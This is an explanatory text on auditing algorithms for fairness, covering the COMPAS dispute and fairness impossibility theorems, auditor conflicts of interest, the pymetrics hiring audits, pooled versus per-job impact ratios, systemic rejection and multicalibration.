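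The most radical option is not to use the system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, in which 24 of the systems were abandoned in at least one place. Some critics objected to what a system was for, so a more accurate version would not have satisfied them. Tenants in a Brooklyn apartment complex, for instance, opposed their landlord's plan to control entry with facial recognition. No fairness metric could have settled whether the landlord should scan their faces. In hiring or welfare, though, abandoning the system leaves the decision to people, who can also be biased.

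Abandoning a system also doesn't repair the harm it has done. In most of the cases where an organisation dropped a system already in use, it did not reconsider past decisions. However, British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing.

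### Replies from finance and from successful audits

Defenders of auditing reply that financial audits had the same conflict of interest and that governments reduced it. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and many observers think Andersen's fear of losing the client contributed to Enron overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and required audit firms to replace the lead partner on each audit periodically. Auditors who break the independence rules now risk fines or a ban from the industry.

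These reforms did not stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors. Raji, Xu and colleagues compared ten third-party audit schemes, from children's products to nursing homes, and found that the audited company selects and pays the auditor in six of them. All six require auditors to be accredited, and two require companies to change auditors periodically. The evidence that changing auditors helps is mixed, because a new auditor looks at the company afresh but knows less about it. The evidence for supervision is better, since auditors whom the oversight board could inspect did higher-quality work than those it could not. For AI audits, 75% of respondents to a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues described regulation as absent or barely present.

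Defenders can also point to audits that led to change. Johnson and colleagues found that large, targeted audits were highly effective, and that many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. An investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, helped end a formula that favoured wealthy urban patients when allocating donated livers. Even an internal review can stop a project. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after its own staff found that it discriminated against women.

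Most of these successes came from outsiders who chose their own targets and published what they found. They are evidence against the claim that audits never work, but they do little to rebut the criticism of confidential, client-controlled audits. Press coverage and litigation also contributed. Oregon halted a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story, although the project had been running for four years. In Idaho, lawyers spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over cuts to home care.

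### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A regulator could test the critics' claim about payment by assigning auditors at random to some hiring tools and letting vendors choose the auditors for others. If both groups had the same access and reported equally serious problems equally often, the claim would be much weaker. If the assigned auditors found more problems, and a second check confirmed their findings, the critics would be right.

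The existing studies don't show how often audits lead to repairs. The survey relied on auditors' own accounts, and Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public information to reconstruct what happened, which probably favoured prominent campaigns. To find out, the regulator could record the problems each audit uncovered and measure the systems again a year later.

The claim that a passed audit deflects scrutiny is the least tested. The HireVue and Clearview cases show that companies publicise favourable results, but not that regulators or courts went easier on them as a result. A researcher could compare complaints about audited and unaudited systems with similar faults. The critics' case would be stronger if regulators dismissed more of the complaints about audited systems, and weaker if the audit reports helped people prove their complaints.

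## Can different fairness criteria be met at once?

Two auditors with the same data can disagree about whether a system is fair if they use different fairness criteria. The best-known case is the dispute over the COMPAS risk tool, which led researchers to ask whether any tool could have met both sides' criteria.

### The figures in the COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. It kept only the scores from before trial and matched them to later court and jail records. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

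| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to COMPAS's error rates because the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white ones and missed white reoffenders much more often than Black ones. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of racial bias and defends the tool by citing predictive parity. Among those flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, a gap just short of statistical significance.

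Both sides had calculated correctly, but they divided by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, who make up 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of the 2,174 it flagged. For white defendants, the shares are 23% and 41%.

Chouldechova found that error rates differed between Black and white defendants at every cutoff she tried, including the higher one preferred by critics who thought ProPublica's was too low. Differences in criminal history explained only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as great after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

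She also calculated how the gap could affect sentencing. If judges added 12 months to the sentence of everyone COMPAS flagged, then among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have made all of these rates equal. Her proof uses only the definitions of the rates. Take a group of n people with base rate p, and write TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for precision. The group has n × p people with the outcome, and the tool flags a share TPR of them:

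TP = n × p × TPR

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), which rearranges to give the number of false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate divides this number by the n × (1 − p) people without the outcome. Substituting the first two lines gives the identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ, because with PPV and TPR fixed, the false positive rate is proportional to p / (1 − p). The exceptions are a tool that makes no false positives and one that finds no true positives. In the COMPAS data, p / (1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even a version with equal PPV and TPR would therefore have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

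The same thing happens with the screening tool from the two-group example, where 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. Suppose the vendor holds both precision and the true positive rate at 0.8 in each group:

FPR for A = 0.5 / 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.8 = 20%

FPR for B = 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.8 = 8.6%

In group B, the tool would select 60 unqualified applicants instead of 140. An unqualified applicant would be less than half as likely to get an interview in B as in A. The tool would select 300 people in total from B, compared with 500 from A, so the impact ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.60. Fixing predictive parity would therefore make the result worse on two other criteria.

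In Chouldechova's analysis, equalizing precision and false positive rates between groups would mean that COMPAS missed about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thought it might sometimes be better to let precision differ and equalize false positive and false negative rates, which a court could do by using a different cutoff for each group.

The identity also explains the effect of a mistake in ProPublica's data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes precision, which depends on the proportion of reoffenders. It hardly changes the error rates, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

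### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a cutoff. They asked for three things:

- Calibration within each group.
- The same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome.
- The same average score in both groups for people who don't.

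"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three fairness conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, average scores are equal across groups among people who have the predicted outcome, and average scores are equal across groups among people who do not. The paper proves that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

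The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of everyone else. Then:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, or x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

For group A this becomes x = 1 − y, and for group B it becomes x = 0.43 × (1 − y). The second and third conditions require the same x and y in both groups, and the two equations agree only at y = 1 and x = 0, where every qualified applicant scores 1 and every unqualified applicant scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same. The vendor could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, although that would not help an employer choose between applicants.

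The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a judge or recruiter who estimated probabilities by hand would face the same conflict. But it doesn't rule out every kind of fairness. A tool can still meet equalized odds alone, as the screening tool does. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes Reich and Vijaykumar's result that a developer can sometimes design calibrated scores so that the decisions based on them have equal error rates. The precision of those decisions would still differ between the groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires. The theorem also covers only outcomes that either happen or don't. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) constructs an example in which an imperfect prediction of a numerical outcome is both calibrated and balanced, even though the groups' averages differ.

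The theorem also doesn't establish which condition to drop, and Kleinberg and his co-authors made no recommendation. It applies to the recorded base rates, whether or not they are accurate. Chouldechova points out that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so a difference in recorded base rates may partly reflect whom the police catch.

### Adding selection rates

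Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria as well. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines when a tool that meets one of these two criteria can also meet the other. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is:

(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR − FPR)

For the screening tool, this is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points, which matches the gap between 50% and 38%. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it does no better than random selection.

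Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that, when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can fully satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. They also show how much unfairness a useful tool must accept. For a yes-or-no decision:

selection-rate gap + error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

Here the error-rate gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. The screening tool has no error-rate gap, and its 12-point selection gap is the smallest possible without one for a tool that separates qualified from unqualified applicants this well. The vendor might reduce the selection gap to 6 points by accepting an error-rate gap of 6 points, but it can't bring the sum of the two gaps below 12 points without making the tool less informative.

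The paper also shows that passing any finite list of such criteria doesn't guarantee fairness. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity between the groups, such as the share selected. If the groups' data differ at all, some average outside the list will differ even when every average on the list matches. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate based on a checklist, but the remaining difference doesn't necessarily harm anyone. In the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after the researchers accounted for the two most informative criteria.

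### Approximate fairness in practice

Few auditors insist on exact equality. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but they did not settle how near is enough. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and precision to differ slightly between groups. They found that a tolerance of 5 percentage points often made it possible to meet all three criteria when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

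The screening tool shows what this can look like with base rates 20 points apart. Suppose a better model produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 375 of 500 | 240 of 300 | |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 67 of 500 | 60 of 700 | |
| True positive rate | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| False positive rate | 13% | 9% | 5 points |
| Precision | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
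| Selection rate | 44% | 30% | 14 points |

All three rates that Bell and colleagues studied are within 5 points. The model is also more accurate, with 1,688 correct decisions out of 2,000, up from 1,600. This fits their finding that better predictions make it easier to satisfy several criteria at once. But the impact ratio is 0.68, so the employer would still fail the four-fifths rule.

Bell and colleagues then tested five real datasets on exams, school performance, loans, diabetes and US census responses. For 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, they looked for a list of people that approximately met all three criteria. They allowed 30% of the people on each list to be there in error. Some length of list worked for all but 3 combinations. One exception was a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and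 9% for urban students. Lists were easier to find when base rates were close to each other or close to 50%. Comparing smaller groups, such as women of a particular race, usually made the task harder because their base rates differed more.

These results are encouraging, but the search program knew everyone's true outcome when it built the lists. A vendor has to predict outcomes from applications, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would choose such a list. They also summarise more direct evidence that a model can meet a single criterion with little loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani equalized false negative rates without losing precision in four public-policy problems where an agency could help only a limited number of people.

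### What happens when a developer enforces a criterion

Post-processing, the most common way to enforce a fairness criterion on a finished model, changes the model's decisions without retraining it. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used program that gives each group its own threshold. The eight evaluations covered 21 combinations of model and dataset in criminal justice, income, law, consumer lending, agricultural lending, health care and education.

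Enforcing demographic parity narrowed the gap in selection rates more often when the original gap was large. When the gap was above 20 percentage points, it narrowed in 9 of 14 combinations. For one model that predicted who would pass the bar exam, the gap fell from 35 points to 3. When the original gap was below 5 points, enforcing parity widened it in 3 of 4 combinations. In one agricultural lending model, the gap between types of business grew from 0.9 points to 3.1.

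Most of the failures with large gaps were due to measurement. Four involved groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, including a single Native American defendant in the COMPAS data. Once Narla left out groups this small, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 combinations. The remaining failure involved a model that predicted students' grades. The program had chosen its thresholds using the same records that the model was trained on, where the predictions were unrealistically good. With thresholds chosen using separate records, the gap fell from 24 points to less than 1, instead of rising to 36.

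The evidence that enforcement harms systems with small gaps is weaker. It comes from four combinations in two lending datasets, and one of the three increases was only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. Two of the eight evaluations also used the same bar exam records, so the results for large gaps include those records twice.

A better ratio can also hide harm to every group. One consumer-lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After post-processing, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. A lender that used these predictions would turn away many reliable borrowers, rich and poor. Not all of this was due to the fairness constraint, since the program also changed the relative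 weights of false positives and false negatives, and Narla did not test that change separately.

The loss of accuracy varied even on the same data. In one evaluation with the bar exam data, three models each reduced the selection gap by about 96%, but two lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy and the third lost only 1. A vendor that tried only one of the two models with the larger loss might wrongly conclude that fairness requires giving up that much accuracy. An employer may be unable to use this method, because US law has barred different cutoff scores by race or sex in hiring since 1991.

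### Facts, values and a record of the choice

Evidence can settle part of the choice between criteria. An auditor can measure the base rates, check the label behind them and estimate what would be lost by meeting each criterion. Correcting the label sometimes reduces the conflict. If managers' unfairly low ratings had caused 60 capable applicants in group B to be counted as unqualified, the group's true base rate would be 36%, and the difference from group A would be 14 points instead of 20. A more accurate model could reduce the conflict further.

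Someone must still decide who should bear the burden. Equalized odds gives qualified applicants the same chance in both groups, but managers meet more unqualified people from B. With predictive parity, managers can trust the list equally for both groups, but fewer people from B get an interview. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that courts might give priority to error rates and employers to selection rates. Their proofs don't support this preference over another, though many people would agree with it.

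Facts are more useful for choosing a fairness criterion once people agree on a goal. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* describes a model by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to obey the law partly according to how courts will judge them. If the evidence is equally informative about both groups, the rule that minimises crime also gives them equal error rates. This is a practical reason to choose equal error rates, but only for someone who wants to minimise crime and accepts the model's assumptions.

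Since an organisation can't avoid this decision, an auditor should be able to see how it was made. Bell and colleagues recommend that developers set the tolerance in advance, in consultation with experts and the people affected. Otherwise a vendor could calculate every metric and then announce that it had always cared most about the one it passed. The tolerance also needs a statistical test, for the reasons Ferrara gives about small groups. A record for the screening tool might look like this:

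| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The harm to prevent | Qualified applicants miss an interview because of their group |
| The criterion and the reason for it | Equal true positive rates, because they measure this harm directly |
| The criteria the tool fails | Impact ratio 0.76; precision 80% for A and 63% for B |
| Base rates and their source | 50% and 30%, from managers' ratings, with the results of a check against work output |
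| Tolerance and test, with the date | A gap of at most 10 points, with the whole 95% confidence interval inside that limit; agreed before testing |
| Alternatives | Other models and thresholds, their results and the reasons for rejecting them |
| Who decided | The manager responsible, the people consulted and any objections |
| When to reconsider | A new version, threshold or job, or a large change in base rates |

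A vendor has more reason to leave out the entry on failed criteria than any other, because it gives rejected applicants and regulators the figures they need to challenge the choice of criteria.

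## Can one aggregate figure describe a whole system?

After choosing a fairness criterion, an auditor still has to decide which decisions to count together. A vendor may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs, and a single ratio for all of them can be correct without describing any of them. Suppose a tool assesses 200 people for each of two jobs:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
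|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Office job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in each job, but the gaps are in opposite directions and cancel out in the total. A group B applicant for the office job does not benefit from the tool's higher selection rate for group B in the warehouse job.

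Pooling can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose an employer selects 60% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% from each for a more competitive job. If 80 people from A and 20 from B apply for the easier job, and 20 from A and 80 from B apply for the harder one, the pooled selection rates are 52% for A and 28% for B. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.54, although the two groups have equal selection rates within each job. Both examples are forms of Simpson's paradox, in which the pattern in a total differs from the pattern in its parts.

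### What the pymetrics audit covered

The hiring vendor pymetrics is a good real example because researchers have examined both its code and its results. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, some of the employer's successful staff play the same games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish them from other people in its database by how they play. The model then recommends applicants who play like those staff.

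Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a set of past players who had reported their sex and race. The set typically contained more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each group. The model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule at two cutoffs, one that passed the top half of players and one that passed the top 30%.

Pymetrics paid Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues to examine its code, and they audited this process in 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) reported that the code applied the rule correctly and did not use sex or race to train the models. The auditors tried to get a biased model past the check by feeding in distorted data about an employer's staff, and failed. A data scientist could have skipped the check, because the production system did not repeat it. To prevent this, pymetrics required its data scientists to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions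 and had a second data scientist review each model.

The team also looked into missing game data. When players skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median for all players. This could have distorted the bias test, because some groups had more gaps than others and groups often played differently. But when the team filled the gaps by other methods, the model still passed at all but the strictest cutoffs.

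Before starting, Wilson and colleagues had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance or how pymetrics checked its models once employers were using them. Their conclusion that pymetrics had passed therefore applied only to its test before release. They warned that past players might not resemble the applicants for a particular job.

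Others treated the result as a strong endorsement. *Can AI be Accountable?* presents the audit as an example of good accountability. The company, pymetrics (2023), told customers that it corrected each of its algorithms to comply with EEOC rules.

The company's researchers also published results for about 400,000 real applicants, who had been assessed by 60 models built in 2019 and 2020. On average, Black applicants passed at 0.93 times the white rate and women at 0.98 times the men's rate. However, the ratios for Black applicants varied from model to model, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8, though some of those low ratios could have been due to chance.

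### Testing one position at a time

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses far more data, covering 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data came from pymetrics, which could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings. The researchers treated "not recommended" as a rejection because the average position had 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read in full.

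| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

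All the pooled ratios exceed 0.8, as they did in the company's own analysis. But the EEOC guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues tested every position for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if a group's selection rate was less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group and the gap was statistically significant.

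For Black applicants, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) met both conditions. To account for the number of tests, the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps false alarms to about 5% of the flagged positions on average. This left 82 positions (10.6%).

Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the research, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but this is the share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of the positions was 30.7%. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as applicants from the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

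The pooled and separate results differed mainly because pooling averaged large gaps in some positions with small gaps in many others. Stanford HAI illustrates the difference with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Strong opposite preferences like these can rarely have cancelled out in the real data, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Grouping the positions by occupation did little to reveal the gaps. In computing and mathematical jobs, Black applicants had an average ratio of 0.81, just above the limit, but 16.7% of the positions showed adverse impact against them.

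In each position, the researchers compared every group with whichever group did best, which tends to exaggerate gaps because a small group may do best by luck. But they tested Hispanic and white applicants in the same way and found adverse impact against them in fewer than 1% of positions, so this exaggeration can't explain most of the result for Black applicants. The test could also miss real gaps, especially in positions with few Black applicants. Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants.

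These findings are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues, because a model can pass on a balanced set of past players and fail on the people who apply for one job. They had expected later checks to correct such failures, since pymetrics said it retested models in use and replaced any that failed. The 82 positions cast doubt on how well those checks worked, although some of the positions may have used models that pymetrics later replaced.

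The cause of the gaps is uncertain. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026) with the researchers, Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games correlates with race. For example, one game measures risk-taking by having players pop balloons, and people who have lived in poverty may play it more cautiously. Bana also suspects that the staff whose play served as the benchmark were not very diverse, but stresses that the data contain no causal evidence.

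Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of job performance, so they could not tell whether the models picked good employees or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. Some of the positions may have been outside US jurisdiction.

Pooled figures are useful for measuring how the vendor's tools affected Black applicants' overall chances of a recommendation. Across all the applications, those from Black applicants succeeded 10% less often than those from white applicants. But an employer can't tell from this figure whether its own tool has a problem.

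### Systemic rejection

Even a separate ratio for every position doesn't measure what happens to one person across several applications. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when a person applies to several positions and the vendor's models recommend rejection for all of them.

Some people will have this experience by bad luck, so the researchers needed a baseline. They asked how often it would happen if each decision were independent of the others. If position j recommends a share s_j of its applicants, the probability of k rejections out of k is:

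(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the people who apply to all three will get three rejections. If all three use the same model, 40% will. Each employer's selection rate is 60% in both cases, so comparing selection rates cannot reveal the difference.

In the pymetrics data, systemic rejection was more common than the baseline predicted, however many positions people had applied to. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the decisions were independent, the average position's rejection rate of 41.8% would imply about 3%. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, but only 522 people applied to that many, so this is about 20 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

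Some correlation is likely because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so different models scored the same performance. Employers also shared 42 of the models, though few people applied to two employers that used the same one.

Bommasani and colleagues then checked their baseline against an experiment by Patrick Kline and others, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The baseline predicted those results well. For example, it implied that 33% of fictitious applicants with four applications would hear from no employer, and the actual figure was 29%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore result specifically from one vendor assessing everyone.

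This comparison is less convincing because Kline and his co-authors designed their CVs to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in quality. A weak candidate will do badly with several employers even if the employers choose independently, which would also push systemic rejection above the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues accept that they could not measure applicants' quality and that this limits what they can conclude about systemic rejection, though not about adverse impact.

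They also asked what would happen if people applied more widely. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results, but nobody applies for hundreds of jobs. In a more realistic simulation, people chose from models that had assessed applicants whose choices overlapped with theirs. They would have needed 25 applications each to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

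### The seven stages at Barcelona Activa

An overall figure can also combine several stages of one process. At Barcelona Activa, the public employment agency that Galdón-Clavell audited, an application passes through seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms.
4. The analyst searches for candidates on the TalentClue platform.
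5. The platform returns a selection of profiles.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those the agency recorded as hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only the beginning and end of the process would have found no problem. The shortlists looked different:

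| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women were at a disadvantage for full-time jobs and for those with middle or high salaries, but not for part-time or low-paid ones. In 15 of 20 sectors, they also tended to match with lower-paid vacancies than men did, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

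The agency did not systematically follow up its shortlists, so the near-equal shares among people hired may leave out many hires. The salary comparison must also leave out many records, since men's shortlisting rate was below 9.5% in each of the three salary bands but 11.9% overall.

Galdón-Clavell does not attribute the gaps to any one cause. The platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates may all have contributed, and the data do not include skills or work experience. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex, but nobody recorded whether they did. The agency also shortlisted people with higher qualifications about 40% less often than high-school graduates, perhaps because it considered them overqualified. Women were more likely to have such qualifications, so a preference for less qualified candidates could have reduced their chances even if analysts ignored sex.

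Selection rates also would not show that a group is missing from the data altogether. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the data. They may not have registered, the agency's searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. An auditor can notice this only by comparing the applicants with the population the service is supposed to reach.

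Galdón-Clavell runs Eticas, an audit firm whose method the study used, and so has a commercial interest in the study's recommendation that organisations evaluate their systems continuously. That interest is less relevant to the ratios. The study also argues that aggregate figures usually miss problems of this kind, but the records of one agency can't establish that.

### Searching for disadvantaged subgroups

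Breaking results down by job or stage doesn't help if the auditor chooses the wrong groups of people. If the example at the start of this section compared women and men instead of warehouse and office jobs, the tool would select 40 of 100 women from A, 60 of 100 women from B, 60 of 100 men from A and 40 of 100 men from B. The selection rate would be 50% for women, for men, for A and for B. An auditor who checked sex and group separately would find equal selection rates, even though women from A are selected at two-thirds the rate of women from B.

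The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering. In the pymetrics data, less than 1% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35% of Black men's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. These shares are not strictly comparable with the 26% for all Black applicants, because each subgroup's rate is divided by the highest rate among a larger number of groups, which makes low ratios more likely.

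Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics was interested in examining such subgroups. But federal regulators did not require it, and choosing a less accurate model for the sake of subgroups might have exposed the company to a legal challenge.

Kearns and colleagues proposed auditing a large collection of subgroups at once. Their version of demographic parity requires, for every subgroup in the collection:

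share of all applicants in the subgroup × gap between its selection rate and the overall rate ≤ a chosen limit

In the example, women from A are a quarter of the applicants, and their selection rate is 10 percentage points below the overall rate of 50%. Multiplying this gap by their share of applicants gives 2.5 points, which exceeds a limit of 1 point. This weighting stops a handful of people from deciding the result, but it also leaves small groups with little protection. If a subgroup makes up 1% of applicants and the tool selects none of them, the product is only 0.5 points, and the tool passes.

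With ten yes-or-no characteristics, an auditor can define 59,048 subgroups by specifying some or all of them. Instead of checking each one, the auditor can train a second model to predict the tool's decisions from these characteristics. If the model finds a simple rule that picks out people whom the tool rarely selects, such as "women over 40 from group A", the auditor investigates that subgroup. The auditor should then measure the gap again on new applicants, as with a search for a less discriminatory model. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the worst-treated subgroup can be very hard for a computer, though approximate methods often work in practice.

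Having many subgroups is less of an obstacle than having small ones. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the share of all applicants who both belong to a certain subgroup and get selected. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, guarantees an estimate within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, from about 18,000 applicants. Doing this for all 59,048 subgroups at once takes about 73,000 applicants, four times as many. But a 1-point error matters more for smaller subgroups. If a subgroup makes up a quarter of all applicants, the result is a 4-point error in its estimated selection rate. If it makes up 1%, the error can be as large as the difference between selecting everyone in the subgroup and selecting no one.

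Most employers have far fewer applicants than this. An auditor who combined two sexes, six racial groups, five age bands and disability status would have 120 subgroups. The average pymetrics position, with 2,404 applications, would have about 20 applications per subgroup, or about 8 if only 40% of people reported their race. An auditor needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, and more after correcting for the number of tests.

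### How multicalibration works

Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced it, require a score to be calibrated within every subgroup on a chosen list, not just within a few broad groups. For every subgroup g and score s:

P(qualified | score = s, subgroup g) ≈ s

Suppose 100 women and 100 men from group B all have a score of 0.5. Of these 200 people, 100 are qualified, so the score is calibrated for B as a whole, but 70 of the qualified people are women and only 30 are men. If the employer interviews only people who score above 0.6, it rejects all 200, including the 70 qualified women.

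A developer can correct this step by step by finding a subgroup and score level where the score differs from the actual share of qualified people by more than some tolerance, changing those people's scores to match that share, and searching again. Here, the women's scores would rise to 0.7 and the men's would fall to 0.3, so the women would get interviews. The average squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, would drop from 0.25 to 0.21. Every correction reduces this error, which can't fall below zero, so the procedure must eventually stop. By this measure, multicalibration makes predictions more accurate.

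The procedure needs a lot of data because it divides each subgroup further by score. With 120 subgroups and ten score levels, the average pymetrics position would have two applications in each of the 1,200 combinations. Correcting scores on so little evidence would mostly add noise, so a developer has to ignore small subgroups or combine them.

Multicalibration also can't correct a biased label. If managers underrate women from group B, a multicalibrated score will reproduce those low ratings. Similarly, calibrating the health-care algorithm to cost in ever smaller groups would have left its bias in place.

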